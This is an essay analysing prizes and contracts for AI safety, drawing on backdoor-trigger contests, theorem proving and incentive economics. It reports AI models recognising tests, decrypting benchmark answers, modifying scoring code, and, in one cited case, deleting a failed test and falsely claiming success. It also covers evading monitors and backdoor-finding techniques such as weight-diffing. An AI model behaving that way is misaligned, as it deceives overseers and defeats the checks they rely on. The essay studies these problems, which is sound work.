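Organisers can't tell how many faults contestants have missed in an ordinary model, because nobody knows how many it contains. If they plant the faults themselves, they can tell which ones contestants missed. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did this in a February 2026 contest with $50,000 in prize money, according to Delaney. They had trained three large language models to behave normally until a user typed a particular kind of message, and contestants had to find the message and what it did.

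zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, says that contestants received the models' complete weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), remote access to the running models, and a smaller model to practise on. The organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of graphics-chip time to plant the triggers. At $2 an hour, that would cost $40,000, almost as much as the purse.

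*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, relays the organisers' announcement that about 15 people solved the practice model and three solved the first large model. Nobody fully identified the triggers in the other two. The first model's trigger was a grid of letters and dots representing a position in the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die according to fixed rules. When a user typed such a grid, the model worked out the next position.

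The organisers could deal with mistaken claims more easily because they knew the answer. Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three large models. A panel without an answer key might have found such a detailed report persuasive or spent weeks arguing about it, but the organisers could compare it with what they had planted.

An answer key is useful only if contestants trust it. In another contest, ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* offered $51,200 for finding a trigger in one of seven small models, and promised to publish the sealed answer alongside a commitment registered beforehand. Such a commitment is usually a published code calculated from the answer, and anyone can later repeat the calculation to check that the answer hasn't changed.

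### What the answer key leaves out

An answer key records what the organisers meant to plant, which may differ from what the model learned. In Jane Street's practice model, the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model spell out the golden ratio. But many general mentions of pi also worked. One contestant, in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, found several messages that produced the golden ratio and spent a long time looking for the "true" one. The contestant's description of the model's behaviour was accurate but didn't match the key.

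The key may also exclude faults that a safety funder would care about. When tushard put the line "Current year: 2025." in the first large model's background instructions and asked for a login program, the model repeatedly wrote one that compared passwords in plain text, which is insecure. It used a safer method without the line, with the year changed to 2026, or with the colon removed. This was unrelated to the planted trigger, so it was a false positive for the contest. It may have been an accident of wording, but a company using the model to write software would want to know about it.

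Planted faults can also be easier to find because a clean copy of the model exists. The contestant who puzzled over pi spent most of a month studying the large models' replies and internal activity without success. On the last day, the contestant subtracted the original public model's weights from those of the altered one. The differences suggested the letter O and dots, and another AI system helped connect these clues to the Game of Life. This is a legitimate way to discover tampering with a public model, but when a fault develops during a company's ordinary training, there is no otherwise identical model without the fault to subtract.

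The same approach did not reveal the other two triggers, although the organisers had built all three models from the same original. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that its organisers tried published detection tools on the seven small models, and all those that could run on a language model missed the trigger. A couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the altered one. These organisers had an interest in making their puzzle sound difficult, but both contests suggest that a method can work on one kind of planted fault and fail on another. Methods that find planted faults could be even less reliable on natural ones.

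### From planted bugs to real ones

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offers more encouraging evidence, though it concerned ordinary software. About 40 teams built AI systems to find and repair security flaws without human help. Seven finalists received $2 million each in 2024, and the top three shared another $8.5 million in August 2025. DARPA planted flaws in widely used open-source programs and awarded points for finding them and for repairing them without breaking the program. Faster and more accurate work earned more points.

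In the final, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, so their skill carried over, at least partly, to flaws that arise in ordinary software development.

Software engineers have long used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain:

total real flaws ≈ real flaws found × (planted flaws ÷ planted flaws found)

With DARPA's figures, this gives 18 × 70 ÷ 54, or about 23 real flaws, of which the systems missed about five. The estimate assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If the systems were half as likely to find a real flaw as a planted one, they caught about 39% of the real flaws, and the total is nearer 47.

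Engineers can test whether planted software flaws are as hard to find as accidental ones, because they can often prove a suspected flaw is real by feeding the program an input that makes it crash. They can also study thousands of past flaws and plant similar ones. Researchers have few confirmed examples of a language model developing a hidden harmful aim by accident, and no equivalent of a crash to confirm a new one. They therefore cannot yet say whether planted aims are easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

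A better contest would pay for a detection method instead of a single answer. Organisers could run each method on hidden models, some clean and others with faults planted by different teams in different ways, and count both misses and false alarms. *Poser*, one of the SafeBench winners, already supplies 324 pairs of models for this kind of work, with one model in each pair trained to be aligned and the other trained to be deceptive. Delaney suggests a similar contest for AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely without trusting them. Contestants would use a weak model to supervise a stronger one trained to misbehave, and would have to catch its harmful actions with a minimum reliability on a fixed computing budget. A detection method that passed would have worked on several kinds of deliberate fault, but organisers could include accidental faults only if they had already found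 them some other way.

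## Whether a safety outcome can be written into a contract

Contest organisers can use an answer key to tell who has found a planted flaw. A safety funder ultimately wants AI systems that behave well, and nobody has an answer key for that. A contract that pays for good behaviour can fail because nobody can define the target, because the target is defined but nobody can check whether an entry meets it, or because the check works on honest entries but stops working once people are paid to pass it.

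These failures need different remedies. A funder who can't state the target has to narrow it or pay for more basic research. One who can state the target but can't check whether it has been met needs better ways to measure it. If gaming is the only problem, continually changing the test may be enough.

### Five targets in order

The table ranks five possible targets by how safely a funder could promise money for them.

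| Target | Can the funder state it? | Can anyone check it? | Could people game the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer-checked theorem | Yes, exactly | Yes, within hours or days | Only through a badly chosen statement |
| A hardware device with set tolerances | Yes, apart from resistance to attack | Yes, in a laboratory | Yes, but engineers can try to break it first |
| Detection of planted flaws | Yes | Yes, with an answer key | Yes, by learning how the organisers plant flaws |
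| Good behaviour in deployment | Partly | Slowly, and rare failures escape | Yes, and the model itself may do it |
| "Alignment solved" | No | No | Nobody could tell |

A target's rank has little to do with its value. Solving alignment would be worth more than the other four targets combined, and a theorem might be worth nothing.

Delaney considers hardware for verifying computation the most promising subject for a safety prize, and mentions a proposal to refit data centres so that they can run AI models but not train new ones. A funder could specify the price of such a device, how much it may slow the chips and how often it may confuse training with running a model, much as the vaccine donors wrote a product profile. Engineers could measure all three. Resistance to tampering is harder to specify, because it has no natural unit and the device would spend years in a building whose owner might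 want to defeat it.

A contest to detect planted flaws is as easy to score as a device. It ranks lower because the device is what the funder wants, while a planted flaw is only a substitute for a natural one.

### A proof that nobody had to read

Mathematicians have the best checks. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, ran to 17 million lines, far more than any referee could read.

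Volunteers certified Alpöge's proof the next day. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct and that the code compiled. Dozens of people reported compiling it on their own machines. Checks with two independent tools showed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They ran on an inert exported copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

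Repeating the work takes little more than computing power. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a full check on the University of Waterloo's servers by 21 November. A few days later, a group that included Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers accepted in a five-hour run.

The contract terms were also ready in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, well before anyone could prove it. A funder could have promised money for a proof of that statement and paid within days.

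The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the proof, will take longer. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a Chinese news article, its rules require formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and international acceptance. Those rules are sensible for a proof that people have to read, and people will need a long time to digest this one. The rules also cover whether mathematicians have learned anything from the proof, which Lean doesn't check.

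### Choosing what to prove

A computer can check a proof, but a person still has to check that the theorem is the one the funder wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that compile and look like Fermat's Last Theorem. But the statement in the code is false, because the theorem concerns positive whole numbers and Lean's natural numbers include zero, which allows 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

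In that example, the slip makes the statement impossible to prove, and the funder loses only time. A slip that makes a hard theorem trivially true can cost the funder the prize money. Suppose a sponsor offers a prize for proving that every coherent agent that follows certain rules will allow people to shut it down. If the rules are the two that Maximilian Snyder showed to be incompatible, no coherent agent follows them, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean would accept the proof. The sponsor could guard against this by also requiring an example of an agent that meets the conditions, but only after noticing the danger.

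Mismatches between code and claim are common enough to matter. Xena examined the 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI had released the month before, and found about 38 in which the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a sponsor who paid for every paper with working code would have paid for a mismatch about 13% of the time.

The statement can also be long. A draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, even though mathematicians already agree on them.

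Safety has no such agreed definitions. A simple safety theorem would have the form

for every input x in X, f(x) is in S

where f is the AI system, X is the set of situations it may meet, and S is the set of acceptable actions. For a small component this is manageable. A funder could pay for a proof that a controller cuts the power within ten milliseconds of a signal, since engineers know what all of those words mean. For a general assistant, S has to exclude every action that would do serious harm. The same chemistry lesson might help a student or a poisoner, so S can't be a list of forbidden sentences. It has to depend on who is reading and what they do next, and that requires a theory of much of the world.

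*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The new version passed its tests but had stopped storing data. The test values followed a pattern, so the program could calculate each answer on request. Nobody had written down that a database must keep what users put into it, or tested it with unpredictable values. A formal proof would have caught the failure only if somebody had included that requirement.

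Theorems are good prize targets for the parts of safety that people can already define, such as small controllers and results about idealised agents. Showing that a theorem makes a real system safe still requires argument, so a sponsor who wants to pay for that step needs a panel to judge it.

### Contracts with gaps in them

Economists have studied such gaps for decades under the name of incomplete contracts, which do not settle what each side must do in every situation. Sometimes nobody foresaw the situation, and sometimes both sides can see that the work is bad but neither could prove it to a court. The usual remedy is to specify who decides what the contract leaves open, which a prize sponsor does by appointing judges.

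*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) treats the reward a developer gives an AI system as a kind of contract, which will leave things out for the same reasons that other contracts do. In one example, a robot earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round the vase, relying on common sense, social norms and some idea of what a court or an employer would say. The robot has none of these unless somebody builds them in.

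A prize for alignment therefore involves two incomplete contracts. The funder can't fully specify what the researcher should deliver, largely because the researcher can't fully specify what the AI should do. If the funder could write a complete and checkable description of an aligned system, developers could train their systems to meet it, and much of the problem would be solved before anyone won the prize.

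Checking a solution is often easier than producing one, as with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A check might also be good enough to judge ten finished systems but far too slow or expensive to use millions of times in training. In that case, a prize could be useful even though the check is not itself a solution. But someone has to build the check first, and a grant would probably have to fund that work.

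### Paying for part of the job

Even a good check covers only part of what the funder wants, and paying for that part can damage the rest. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) examined workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. When the tasks compete for the worker's time, a strong reward for the measured one draws effort away from the others. A teacher who gets a bonus for test scores, for example, has a reason to neglect students' curiosity and clear thinking. In one of Holmström and Milgrom's cases, the employer does best by paying a fixed wage with no bonus, even though a good measure of one task is available.

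A small version of the model shows how this works. A research team divides its effort between t₁, work that raises a safety score, and t₂, safety work that the score does not capture. The team cares about both, and each unit is worth 1 to it. The sponsor adds a bonus b for each unit of t₁. Effort costs the team

½ × (t₁² + t₂² + t₁t₂)

and the last term makes each kind of work harder as the team does more of the other. The team does best by choosing

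t₁ = ⅔ + (4/3)b and t₂ = ⅔ − (2/3)b

If the finished system is safe only to the extent that the team has done both, its safety might be t₁ × t₂.

| Bonus | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus improves safety because the team works harder overall. A bonus of 0.5 leaves safety at its starting level, and a bonus of 1 eliminates it, even though the score triples.

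The result depends on the two kinds of work competing. If improving the score also taught the team how to do the unmeasured work, a large bonus could raise both. The result also depends on the team caring about safety. A team motivated only by money would have done none of the unmeasured work anyway, so a prize can't distract it from that work. Many safety researchers chose the field because they care about safety, so a badly chosen score would misdirect their effort.

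### What a pass is worth

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. People now quote Goodhart's law in a broader form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The damage this does to a prize is easy to calculate.

Suppose 1,000 teams enter AI systems and 100 of the systems are safe. On a fairly good test, 95% of safe systems pass and 5% of unsafe ones do. That gives 95 safe passes and 45 unsafe ones, so the chance that a passing system is safe is

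95 ÷ (95 + 45) = 68%

Now suppose the teams tune their systems to the test, and 40% of the unsafe ones pass. The test still passes 95 safe systems, but it also passes 360 unsafe ones, so the share of passing systems that are safe falls to 95 ÷ 455, or 21%. If each pass earns $100,000, the sponsor's bill rises from $14 million to $45.5 million, and the cost per safe system rises from about $147,000 to $479,000.

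The original test was always less reliable than it sounds. If only one entry in ten is safe, and the sponsor wants 95% of the systems that pass to be safe, it needs a test that no more than about 0.56% of unsafe systems pass. To confirm a rate that low at the usual 95% confidence level, the sponsor would have to test about 540 systems known to be unsafe and see every one fail. The result would then hold only if the teams did not tailor their systems to the test afterwards.

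Kutasov and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of tuning in *Teaching Claude Why*, which tested several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. Training a model on cases much like a particular test improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Other methods carried over better to different situations. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, for example, cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a quite different task, a test in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas.

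A prize that paid only for the test score could reward both methods equally, and training on near-copies of the test is the obvious shortcut. Encouragingly, the separate audits distinguished the two methods, so a sponsor who prevents contestants from accessing such audits can catch crude tuning, at least in models like these.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike most products, an AI model can game a test itself, even if its maker doesn't. NIST, the American standards agency, describes cases found by other evaluators in which models modified the code scoring them or looked up benchmark answers online. An honest contestant might therefore unknowingly submit an entry that cheats.

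A model may behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons why safety testing before release has become harder, and warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers traced where the habit comes from by examining o3, an older OpenAI model, at different points in the training that improved its abilities. In alignment tests, the share of answers whose written reasoning mentioned that the model might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment exercises. The model also speculated about hidden graders and what they would reward.

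Later alignment training did not reliably remove reasoning about graders or oversight. In a test that gave the model an impossible coding task, the share of answers with such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In another test, which tempted the model to falsify a log, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The second result would be worth paying for if the model had become honest, but the model may instead have stopped writing down its thoughts about being watched. Both would produce the same score, and the researchers could not yet tell which had happened.

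Models can look less safe in tests than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it.

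An error in this direction is hardly better for a prize sponsor. A contestant could raise a model's score by making it better at predicting what the judges were looking for, and the sponsor would then be paying for a model that was no safer.

A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 appears to show the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line hints at what the test is for as well as revealing that it is a test. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

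The same model hardly cheated on most of peralice's other traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system. That complicates good news such as the report, relayed by Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The improvement may well be real, but a sponsor who owed money for it would want to know how much of it remains when the model sees no sign of a test.

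Developers don't yet publish that figure routinely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the company's tools for reading the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of which way awareness shifted those choices, or by how much.

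Interpretability tools might eventually let investigators read off what a model is trying to do, so that they would rely less on its good behaviour in a test. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team reports that a complete explanation of how a model works has proved difficult. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text are doing better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

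A tool can be useful to a company's safety staff long before it is good enough to determine who gets paid. The staff can treat an alarm as a reason to look further, and they don't usually face anyone who profits from silencing it. In a contest, the contestants would profit from silencing it. The OpenAI researchers warn that training a model against its written reasoning, or against detectors that read its internal activity, may only teach it to avoid detection.

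### Watching real use instead

A sponsor could avoid artificial tests by paying for good behaviour in deployment. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) shows that such behaviour can be measured. Zhang's team at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of them. Evasion of monitoring was about as common. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests.

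A contract could promise payment for halving those rates. Both sides would have to agree on a definition of "severe" and a method of reading the transcripts, but they could do this in advance and argue only about borderline cases.

Rare disasters are harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that a failure happens in no more than a fraction r of sessions, an evaluator needs about 3/r sessions without one. A clean record over 8,600 sessions would rule out rates above about one in 2,900. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million clean sessions and a reader who never missed a failure. Even that assumes that future sessions resemble past ones, which is doubtful for a model that can behave differently when the stakes or its opportunities change.

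Real use reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that a limited group used inside the company. The users saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring access. A sponsor who had tied a prize to the old tests might have paid it before anyone noticed these failures.

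Achieving a safety outcome also takes someone else's cooperation. An independent researcher who invents a training method can't deploy a leading model, and a developer that tries the method will change many other things at the same time. If the model then behaves better, the researcher and the developer can both claim the credit.

### Narrower targets

Funders can make these contracts safer in several ways, the simplest of which is to narrow the target. A narrower target is easier to state, and more entries are likely to meet it. If half of the entries in the earlier example were safe instead of a tenth, a pass would be correct 95% of the time before tuning and still 70% of the time after it.

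This solves the problem almost completely for theorems and hardware. It also helps with deployment, since a false report that a test has passed is much easier to identify than "bad behaviour". It doesn't solve the problem for alignment as a whole, because a sponsor can pay for twenty narrow results and still not know whether they add up to a safe system. By the Holmström–Milgrom argument, researchers may neglect the work of combining those results, because nobody has offered a prize for it.

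### Secret and renewed tests

A sponsor that hides its test questions from contestants now has to hide them from the models too, because models look for answers themselves. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model, while taking a public test of web research, sometimes identified the test and decrypted the answers.

A second, new test can restore much of the reliability lost when teams tune their systems to the first. Suppose 10% of systems are safe, and 95% of safe systems pass each test. Of the unsafe systems, 40% pass the first test, and 5% of those also pass the second. Then 83% of the systems that pass both tests are safe, compared with 21% of those that pass the first. If the second test has the same blind spots, and 40% of the remaining unsafe systems pass it, the figure is only 39%. A new test therefore helps much more when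 different people write it in a different way than when it rewords the old one.

Secrecy helps most in contests to detect planted flaws, because organisers can keep planting new flaws by new methods. It helps less in tests of behaviour, because it hides the questions from the contestants but doesn't stop the model from detecting that it is being tested. The Fable result suggests that one line of context may be enough to affect the outcome.

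### Payment in stages

A sponsor can pay part of the reward when an entry passes and hold back the rest until people have used the system. Suppose that in the tuned example the sponsor pays 30% at once and 70% two years later if no serious failure has come to light, and that two years of use expose 60% of the unsafe systems. The share of the money that goes to safe systems rises from 21% to about 31%. Holding back everything would raise it only to about 40%, because 40% of the unsafe systems would still have no known serious failure, and it would exclude teams that can't wait two years to be paid.

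Paying in stages suits hardware and ordinary misbehaviour in deployment, where faults show up with use. It doesn't help with a failure that happens once and does irreparable damage, because by then there may be no point in withholding the sponsor's money.

Delaney suggests another kind of stage, with smaller prizes for partial results and even promising failures, as long as the winners share what they found. These would reduce the duplicated effort that a single large prize encourages. They also let the sponsor revise the target as the field learns more, though this makes the promise to contestants less certain.

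### Paying people to break the winner

In adversarial checking, the sponsor pays someone to show that an apparent winner has failed. This suits hardware especially well because resistance to tampering otherwise has no unit of measurement. The contract can supply one by requiring the device to survive, say, three months of attack by a named team with a set budget. The sponsor can also check a theorem's statement before the contest opens by offering a reward to anyone who finds a trivial way to satisfy it.

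AI developers have begun to let outsiders do something similar for alignment tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing as the company's three ways of measuring alignment, and discusses the limits of each. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which the laboratory's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research, a firm that studies scheming by AI models, describes a longer arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or control.

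Auditing on that scale would be expensive for a prize contest with a hundred entries, so a sponsor would have to reserve it for finalists. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors also have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff find it hard to criticise them.

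Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right. Sampling suits a contract that pays for a lower rate of known kinds of misbehaviour, but only a deliberate search has much chance of finding a failure nobody has seen yet.

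For "alignment solved", the sponsor could at least use adversarial checking and pay if the best available critics fail to break the system within a year. The ELK judges found an objection to every idea they considered, but they were working on paper, against proposals simple enough to explain in a few pages. If a system more capable than its critics survived their attacks, the sponsor would owe the money without knowing whether the system was safe or the critics had missed something.

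## Prizes awarded in hindsight and the trust they require

A sponsor who can't define a safe system may still be able to tell, a few years later, which research helped, and could reward it with a retroactive prize.

Because the sponsor sets no target in advance, researchers have no rule to exploit and no test to tune a model to. Judges can also reward a useful result that nobody thought to ask for, and the sponsor avoids committing money to an approach that researchers may soon abandon. Delaney gives the example of sparse autoencoders, a once-popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

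Judging projects in hindsight can also correct bad first impressions. In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, the judge Austin Chen describes putting dollar values on a batch of finished forecasting projects. Three accounted for almost all the value. Chen had expected one to do well, doubted that the people behind another would ever finish anything, and thought the third looked like a scam.

Finished work is still hard to value. Chen thought any of the figures could be wrong by a factor of two, and noticed that they partly reflected what a project had cost rather than what it had achieved. Alignment research would be harder to value than these projects, which were small and in a field Chen knew well.

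This flexibility makes it harder for researchers to estimate their chance of winning. They don't know the criteria, so they will look for clues in what the judges have praised before. Delaney warns that people may learn to look good to the judges instead of doing good work. A sponsor can reduce the guesswork by explaining what it is likely to reward, which Chen regretted not doing. But the more detailed the guidance, the more it resembles a specification. The judges can still refuse to pay for work that follows the guidance but turns out to be useless, though that freedom also makes their promise to pay harder to rely on.

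### The Corrigibility Research Fund

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began managing a small fund of this kind in 2026. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 that year for research on AI systems that accept correction, about half of it in grants and half in retroactive prizes. Researchers don't have to apply for the prizes, and the same work can win more than once. Harms hoped a grant would get a project started and a prize would reward it once its quality was clear.

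Harms gave out $27,000 in July and announced another $48,000 on 30 September. The money went to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams (Harms, 2026, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*), an average of a little over $6,000 per team.

One award of $14,000 went to Rubi Hudson for what Harms considered perhaps the clearest recent advance, though not a huge leap. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) is about constructing goals that remove an AI's incentive to resist further training. An AI with a partly learned goal has this incentive because it will usually achieve that goal better if nobody changes it.

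Hudson finished the paper in October 2025, before the fund existed, so the prize can't have prompted it. The award can produce additional research only by persuading Hudson or others that future work will be rewarded. According to the announcement, the prizes were for research done in 2026, but Harms included work from the previous few years. This was good for Hudson, but anyone who had started work in 2026 with the September money in mind faced more competition than the announcement had led them to expect.

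Harms acknowledges that the awards were more ad hoc than ideal and represented one person's view, and cautions researchers against reading much into the exact amounts. Harms passed over famous contributors, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, because a modest sum would do more for less established people. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms also mentions being new to grantmaking and managing the fund alone. MIRI's staff can't win, which avoids an obvious conflict of interest but excludes some of the people who know the subject best.

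A single judge with known opinions may reward people who share them. Harms favours training AI systems to be corrigible above all else, but *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* welcomed other approaches. Harms also said in the comments that some of the retroactive prize money had gone to a critic of corrigibility, which is reassuring. But the announcement warned that work with an overly rosy view of corrigibility was less likely to get funding, and then had to add a note telling applicants not to sound gloomier than they were. Statements like these give applicants hints about what to write, even when the judge wants honest disagreement.

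The sums are too small to finance much research. A team with what it judged to be a one-in-four chance of an average award could expect about $1,600 on average, enough to pay for a little over 30 hours' work at $50 an hour. Harms hopes to award more than $60,000 in December and eventually to make the prizes "regular, predictable, and large". In a comment on Delaney's post, Chen suggested an annual "Nobel prize" for AI safety, with prestige as the main reward. Another reader replied that money can help create the prestige.

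Researchers who can't afford to wait could sell part of any future prize to an investor, an arrangement called an impact certificate. Suppose a researcher has a 25% chance of winning $20,000 in a year. An investor who wants an average return of 20% could pay up to about $4,200 today for the whole claim. The fund's announcement encourages such partnerships, but they work well only if investors can tell which projects will succeed. People had invested in Chen's forecasting projects in a similar way, and Chen's impression was that the investors, Chen included, were not very good at choosing projects.

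### A panel that declares alignment solved

Delaney's largest proposal is a prize, perhaps worth billions of dollars, for convincing a diverse panel that someone has solved alignment. It would be best to know this before anyone deploys the AI system, but the panel would then have no hindsight to draw on.

The panel could look at theorems, tests of the new system and experiments on weaker ones. *Agents Gone ROGUE*, for example, presents a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that gives AI agents ordinary computer tasks in which finishing the job conflicts with accepting correction or shutdown. A good score would be some evidence that a training method works on the agents tested. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cautions that methods effective on today's models may not work on more capable ones.

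Testing the new system directly may add little evidence that the alignment method works, because the system may recognise the test. Suppose the panel starts with even odds that the method works, and that a system passes an audit 99% of the time if the method works and 80% of the time if it doesn't. A pass then raises the chance that the method works from 50% to only about 55%.

The sponsor could tell the panel to wait until people had used the system for several years. The panel would then know more, but society would already have taken the risk. Waiting is reasonable if the prize is only meant to motivate research, but the verdict would come too late to serve as a safety certificate. An early award could mislead the public, because a developer could advertise it as proof that its system was safe.

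A diverse panel guards against like-minded experts fooling themselves, but it is also harder to convince that a correct solution works. If ten members each had a 90% chance of recognising a real solution, and decided independently, all ten would agree only 35% of the time. The sponsor could require only a majority instead, but would run a greater risk of paying for a solution that doesn't work.

Delaney hopes advanced AI will eventually do much of the prize judging. Harms has already used Claude to check verdicts on grant applications. AI judges could save experts a lot of time by checking proofs and repeating experiments, but a panel deciding whether AI systems can be trusted could hardly rely on an AI judge's opinion. Delaney also doubts that one huge prize at the end is the best approach, since progress will probably come in many smaller steps.

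### Ten juries for each year's work

A reader of Delaney's post proposed Rolling Hindsight, a scheme that would pay for progress along the way. It would cover ten years of work, and a jury would judge each year's work once a year for the following decade. Each time, the jury would award $10 million to whoever did most to make things go well in the year under review, or split the money between several projects.

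That makes 100 awards and $1 billion in all. The sponsor pays each award in the year a jury judges the work, so the first payment comes in year 2 and the last in year 20. Payments peak at $100 million in year 11, when juries judge work from all ten years.

Later juries can correct earlier ones. A method that looks brilliant after one year and useless after five would win an award or two and then stop winning. Repeated judging also makes the reward less dependent on luck. A project with a 10% chance of impressing any one jury would have a 10% chance of winning a single $100 million prize. If the money were split into ten $10 million prizes, each judged independently, the project would have a 65% chance of winning at least one. The real figure would be lower, because later juries would know what earlier ones had decided.

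The scheme's greatest difficulty is working out who made things go well, especially when the achievement is preventing a disaster. If a company adds a safeguard and nothing goes wrong, the safeguard may have prevented a catastrophe or may have been unnecessary. Jurors would probably favour visible successes over prevention. The reader who proposed the scheme thought nearly everything would depend on picking the jurors and getting them to describe what they would reward. A researcher in the first year would still have to guess how people would see the work ten years later.

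The long wait also makes the awards worth less to a team. One that needs a 20% annual return would value the ten awards for one year's work, $100 million in total, at about $42 million when it finished that work. The delay helps the sponsor, which could cover the entire $1 billion by setting aside about $596 million at the start if its investments earned 5% a year, or about $176 million if they earned 20%.

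### When paying later is cheaper

Delaney's claim that paying later could more than double the value of a donor's money depends on the difference between these two rates of return. Let g be the annual return on the funder's investments and r the return that the research team needs. For the team to value a prize at V today, when payment is t years away, the funder has to promise V × (1 + r)^t. The amount it has to invest today is

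V × ((1 + r) / (1 + g))^t

The table shows what it costs to offer a prize that the team values at $1 million today, with payment in a year.

| Funder's return | Team's required return | Prize promised | Money set aside today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | $1.2 million | $0.60 million |
| 100% | 100% | $2 million | $1 million |
| 4% | 20% | $1.2 million | $1.15 million |
| 4% | 100% | $2 million | $1.92 million |

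Delaney's saving appears only in the first row, where the funder's money grows much faster than the team requires. The delay saves nothing when both sides can double their money.

Some teams might fit that description. A professor with a secure salary and no AI shares might accept a modest return while a donor's AI shares double.

Pull funding has an advantage over holding the money and making grants later. A donor who waits for shares to rise before funding a project also delays the research. With a prize, the research can start now while the money grows, which matters if there isn't much time to solve the problem. But the researchers have to believe that the money will be there when they finish.

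### The Future Fund's $1.5 million offer

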